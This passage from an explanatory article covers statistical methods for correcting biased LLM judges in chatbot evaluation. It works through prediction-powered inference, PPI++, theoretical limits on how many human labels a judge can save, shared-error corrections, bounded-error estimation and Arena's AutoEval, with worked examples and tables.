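
estimate = (1/N) Σ judge score − (1/n) Σ (judge score − human score)

Apart from chance error, the judge's average in step 1 equals the true average plus the judge's bias. Step 3 removes that bias, whatever caused it. A poor judge makes the estimate noisier, but not too high or too low on average. For pass-or-fail verdicts, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for samples of any size.

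Suppose a judge passes 80% of a chatbot's 10,000 answers. People and the judge also grade a random sample of 200 others:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 132 | 8 |
| Person fails | 24 | 36 |

People passed 140 of the 200 answers (70%) and the judge passed 156 (78%), so the judge's estimated bias is 8 points. Subtracting this from its 80% pass rate on the large set gives a corrected rate of 72%. This is higher than the 70% from the human labels alone because the judge passed a smaller share of answers in the sample than in the large set, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than average.

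The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (judge − human) / n + variance of judge / N)

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the first variance is the judge's error rate minus the square of its bias, here 0.16 − 0.08², or about 0.154. The interval is ±5.5 points, compared with ±6.4 from the 200 human labels alone.

A refinement called PPI++ also chooses how much weight, λ, to give the judge:

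estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 gives an estimate that uses only the human labels. In the example, the weight that minimizes noise is 0.65, which gives 70 + 0.65 × 2 = 71.3%, with an interval of ±5.1 points. If the judge is poor, the original method can be less precise than human labels alone, but using the best weight prevents this, at least in large samples.

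The basic idea predates LLM judges. Survey statisticians call it the difference estimator, and in 2018 Chaganty, Mussman and Liang proposed essentially the same correction for automated metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE. It made human labelling only about 10% more efficient, because the metrics correlated weakly with human ratings.

### High agreement and a reversed ranking

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge needs correction even if it agrees with people 90% of the time.

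Let a be the share of answers that the judge wrongly passes and f the share that it wrongly fails. Agreement is then 1 − (a + f), and the judge's bias is a − f. At 90% agreement, a + f is 10%, so the bias can be anything from −10 to +10 points, provided the chatbot gives enough good and bad answers for the judge to make those errors. If the judge scores one chatbot 10 points too high and another 10 points too low, it can reverse a true gap of almost 20 points. An agreement rate of A on both chatbots guarantees the right order only when their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − A). For two chatbots that are two points apart, that guarantee requires more than 99% agreement on each.

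Errors of this kind arise when the chatbots are better than the judge. Suppose a judge marks each chatbot's answers to 100 true-or-false questions by comparing them with its own answers, 90 of which are right. Chatbot X gets those 90 questions right and 2 more, while chatbot Y gets the same 90 right and 8 more.

| | Truly correct | Marked correct by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 92 | 98 |
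| Chatbot Y | 98 | 92 |

On the ten questions that the judge gets wrong, it marks every correct answer as wrong and every mistake that matches its own as correct. Its verdicts are right 90% of the time for both chatbots, but it ranks the worse chatbot above the better one.

Dorner and his co-authors produced the same reversal with GPT-4 as the judge on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-4, which answered 84% of the questions correctly, judged Claude Sonnet and hypothetical improved versions of it, made by correcting some of Sonnet's wrong answers. The effect was weaker when all the chatbots were real. When Llama-3 70B (79% accurate) judged ten leading models of July 2024, the ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

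High agreement isn't necessary for a correct ranking either. A simulated judge whose errors did not depend on which model it was grading ranked the models on MMLU almost perfectly, even though it picked the right answer only 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise.

### How many labels a judge can save

The value of a corrected judge depends on the correlation ρ between its scores and the human scores. A share ρ² of the variance in the human scores is predictable from the judge's scores. With unlimited judge scores, the researcher can average out that share, and only the remaining 1 − ρ² has to come from the human sample. The n labels are therefore worth at most

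n / (1 − ρ²)

| Correlation (ρ) | ρ² | Most that 200 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 267 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 312 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 556 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1,053 |

In the pass-or-fail example, the judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.60 with the human labels. Adding its 10,000 extra verdicts to the 200 human labels gives an estimate about as precise as 309 human labels would give alone. Another million verdicts would raise that equivalent by only three or four labels.

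Dorner and colleagues show that, for pass-or-fail scores, no unbiased method can beat PPI++ with the best weight if people label a random sample and the method uses only the human and judge verdicts.

### Judging a chatbot that is better than the judge

The paper's main theorem concerns new models that may outperform the judge. If the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's true score, ρ² is at most one half. Using the judge can then at most double the effective number of human labels, so 200 labels with the judge give an estimate no more precise than 400 without it.

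The condition is easy to meet when a chatbot is very good. If 90% of its answers are correct, a judge with 90% agreement may be fairly useful or no better than one that passes everything, depending on which errors it makes:

| The judge's 10 errors in 100 answers | ρ² | Most that 200 labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Fails 10 correct answers | 0.44 | 360 |
| Fails 5 correct answers and passes 5 wrong ones | 0.20 | 249 |
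| Passes all 10 wrong answers | 0 | 200 |

A judge with no bias can still be worthless. If people pass 90% of this chatbot's answers and the judge passes a random 90%, the judge's average is exactly right and it agrees with people 82% of the time. But the researcher doesn't know that the average is right, and checking this takes as many human labels as measuring the chatbot directly.

In the true-or-false case, where the chatbot is right whenever the judge is, ρ² can't exceed 1/9, so the 200 labels are equivalent to at most 225.

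The limit rises as the judge becomes more accurate than the chatbot. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the chatbot, where ε is at most 1, the human labels can become up to 2/ε times as valuable. If it makes half as many mistakes, the limit is four.

### What judges saved on real benchmarks

On MMLU, Dorner's team had several leading models of 2024 mark the others by comparing answers. They used each correlation to calculate the largest possible saving in human labels. The saving was below a factor of two, often far below, except when a leading model marked the much weaker Llama-2 7B. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it was below two even when the strongest model marked the weakest.

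When GPT-4's first-turn verdicts on MT-bench were compared with the majority of the expert raters, leaving out ties, the factor by which the judge increased the value of human votes came close to two for some of the six chatbots but never reached it. The theorem doesn't explain this result for most of them, because GPT-4's agreement of about 85% was higher than a typical chatbot's win rate, but a simpler calculation does. When each side wins about half the time, in both the human and the judge's verdicts, ρ is 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate. An agreement of 85% gives a ρ of 0.70 and a factor of 1.96. In pairwise comparisons between similar chatbots, a judge therefore has to agree with people more than about 85% of the time to double the value of their votes, and few judges do so on single votes today.

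In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) measured the saving in human votes on 16,000 Arena votes covering 20 chatbots. They adapted PPI++ to Bradley–Terry ratings, hid most of the human votes and had GPT-4o mini judge all the battles. The corrected ratings were as precise as ratings based on 20% to 25% more human votes. With other judges, the gain ranged from 20% to 35%. By the formula above, these gains correspond to correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. The corrected rankings were also closer to the ranking from all the human votes.

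### Where the factor of two can fail

The theorem compares the judge's agreement rate with the chatbot's score, which makes sense only if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, but checking can be much easier. A judge with access to a shop's database can check whether an agent cancelled the right order, even if it could not have handled the customer itself. A model trained specifically to evaluate answers, using plentiful human data, can also beat the limit.

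The evaluated chatbot may also be weaker than the judge, since companies often use small models to save money. Suppose a small chatbot is right 60% of the time and a strong judge misgrades 5% of the chatbot's answers, wrongly marking as many right as wrong. Then ρ² is 0.80, and 200 human labels combined with the judge's grades are about as informative as 1,000 human labels alone.

Graded scores carry more information than pass-or-fail verdicts. In one test, Llama-3.1 405B gave each MMLU answer a probability of being correct. Using these probabilities always saved more labels than using its yes-or-no verdicts. They reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of slightly more than two for Llama-3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge, but by a factor of less than two for the stronger Claude 3.5 and for slightly weaker models such as GPT-4. Dorner and colleagues prove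 a similar limit for graded scores, but only for prediction-powered inference, not for every unbiased method.

Researchers can also use stratified sampling, in which they divide the questions into groups, such as school subjects, and correct the judge separately in each. A judge that is worse than the chatbot overall may be better in some groups. But when GPT-4 marked the stronger Claude and Llama-3.1 405B, the factor was below two in all 57 MMLU subjects. When those models marked GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in 6 subjects with Claude as the judge and in 1 with Llama.

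These experiments are from 2024. Current judges make far fewer mistakes on the same questions, but so do the new models they judge.

### Each chatbot needs its own labels

Prediction-powered inference estimates the judge's bias towards one chatbot, so comparing ten chatbots takes ten sets of human labels. A tempting shortcut is to measure the judge's error rates once and apply them to every chatbot. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical testing, makes this possible:

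true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − share of bad answers it passes) / J

J is the share of good answers the judge passes minus the share of bad answers it passes. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. In the pass-or-fail example, J is 0.94 − 0.40 = 0.54 and the estimate is 0.40 / 0.54, or about 74%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the shortcut on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two judges assessed answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the answer key replaced human labels. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

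| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw judge | Shared error rates | PPI++ with separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | 14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | 13.7 |

The shared correction gave worse results than the raw verdicts in every case, and its confidence intervals all clearly favored the wrong model. In biology, both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). Applying one chatbot's error rates to the other therefore caused a large error, which dividing by a small J magnified. In mathematics, the shared correction failed even though the difference in J between the two chatbots was small enough to be due to chance.

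PPI++ with separate labels identified the right leader in biology but overstated its lead by about ten points. With judges this poor, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled questions, which may simply have favoured Gemma. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each chatbot, with a confidence interval, and making weaker claims when J is low.

### Using bounds on the judge's error rates

Prediction-powered inference makes no assumptions about how the judge errs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) gains some precision by adding information about the judge's errors. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood, estimates three numbers together: the chatbot's failure rate, the share of failures that the judge catches, and the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The method chooses the values that make all the human and judge verdicts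 most probable, considering only judge error rates within set bounds.

The bounds can come from earlier studies of the judge. In the paper's experiments, they are calculated from the human labels, as the ranges that contain each rate with 75% probability. In the pass-or-fail example, the judge wrongly failed 8 of 140 good answers and correctly failed 36 of 60 bad ones, which gives ranges of about 4% to 9% and 53% to 67%. The best-fitting rates lie inside these ranges, so the bounds don't change the estimated pass rate, which is 71.3%, the same as with PPI++. Bounds matter more when there are so few labels that the best fit would otherwise require implausible error rates.

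If the researcher knew both of the judge's error rates exactly, using its verdicts would multiply the effective number of human labels by 1 + (N/n)ρ². This factor is 19 in the example, so the 200 labels would be as informative as about 3,800. Dorner's limit doesn't apply here because it assumes that the error rates are unknown. But if the researcher assumed the wrong error rates, the estimate would have a bias that more data can't remove. If the researcher assumed that the judge fails 10% of good answers when it actually fails 5.7%, its 80% pass rate would imply a true pass rate of 80% instead of 74%.

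Unlike prediction-powered inference, the method therefore needs yes-or-no labels, an explicit model of the judge's errors, and believable bounds on those errors. Its estimates are less noisy but not guaranteed to be unbiased.

The gains so far are small without stratification. When Llama-3.3 70B judged whether answers from Alpaca-7B were unsafe, the mean squared error was about 9% lower than with PPI++ and similar methods, about the same improvement as having 10% more labels. Stratifying the answers by the judge's confidence and setting separate bounds for each group lowered the error by more than 30% when labels were scarce. Shen and colleagues note that their theory covers fixed error rates, not ranges estimated from labels that the method then reuses.

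### Collecting the labels

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, turns these results into practical advice, along with free software. The main rules are:

- Choose the answers for human labelling at random, and label the same questions for every chatbot in a paired comparison.
- Adjust the judge's prompt on other answers. A judge tuned on the labelled sample will look more accurate there than it is elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.
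- Collect at least 30 human labels per chatbot. The software refuses to calculate a correction with fewer than 15.
- Aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes the labels worth about 1.5 times as many. Below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using.

The gain also depends on how many answers the judge scores. If the judge scores N answers and people label n of them, the labels are worth n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)). At a ρ of 0.6, 200 labels are worth 281 if there are 1,000 answers and 309 if there are 10,200.

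Arawjo found that high agreement can make uncorrected results more misleading. In simulations with biased judges and five-point scales, significance tests on raw scores produced the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when a judge's scores have little random noise. On yes-or-no labels, higher kappas reduced the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce false positives 37% of the time. The corrected tests kept the false positive rate close to the intended 5%.

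In another simulated case, a developer tests whether new style rules improve a chatbot's feedback on 60 practice job interviews. The judge scores feedback out of 25 and gives long answers higher scores, but the new rules make answers shorter. Its scores show effectively no difference between the two versions (−0.08 points), even though they agree closely with human labels (intraclass correlation 0.83). Correcting them with 15 human labels per version, which doesn't require knowing that length was the problem, gives an improvement of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

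In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues tested seven ways of choosing answers to label and estimated a judge's agreement with people up to 41% more precisely than with random sampling. Labels for answers chosen this way can't be used directly in the standard correction, though, because the judge's bias on those answers may differ from its bias on the rest.

### Arena's AutoEval

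Arena has to rate new models before people have voted on them. Since 30 July 2026 it has published provisional scores from AutoEval, the reward model that learned from its past votes. Scoring a new model takes four steps:

1. Arena samples real prompts and answers from its live comparisons.
2. The new model answers the same prompts, and its answer replaces one of the two originals.
3. The reward model scores each answer separately and converts the difference into a probability. For example, it may cast 0.65 of a vote for the new model and 0.35 for its opponent.
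4. Arena combines these votes with the human votes on all the other models and calculates ratings in the usual way.

The result is ready in under an hour. Arena labels it "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

Arena calls the ratings calibrated. Fractional votes help with calibration, as they did for Kargi and Salinas, and training on human votes links the scores to people's choices. Arena also says it has to model ties and calibration explicitly. However, the announcement gives no formula and doesn't report how often answers with a predicted 65% chance of winning won.

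The reported accuracy is for the ratings. Arena trained a version of AutoEval on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on more than 40 models, comparing its scores for later releases with live votes. Most scores fell well within the confidence intervals of the live ratings. AutoEval chose the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their ratings differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. Models less than 5 points apart are indistinguishable in the live votes too. These results are strong because a 15-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only about 52%. However, some of the pairs were much further apart and therefore easier to rank.

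Unlike prediction-powered inference, AutoEval uses no human labels for the new model. It assumes that what people liked in earlier models predicts what they will like in this one. Fiedler's results show that a shared correction can fail badly when a judge treats two models differently. Arena acknowledges that users' preferences and the models both keep changing, and suggests using AutoEval to choose promising models for a full live evaluation.

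The first human votes on a new model could also correct AutoEval's predictions rather than replace them. If those predictions had a correlation of 0.5 with individual votes, combining them with the 1,000 votes that a model needs to enter the leaderboard would give an estimate as precise as one from up to 1,333 votes alone.
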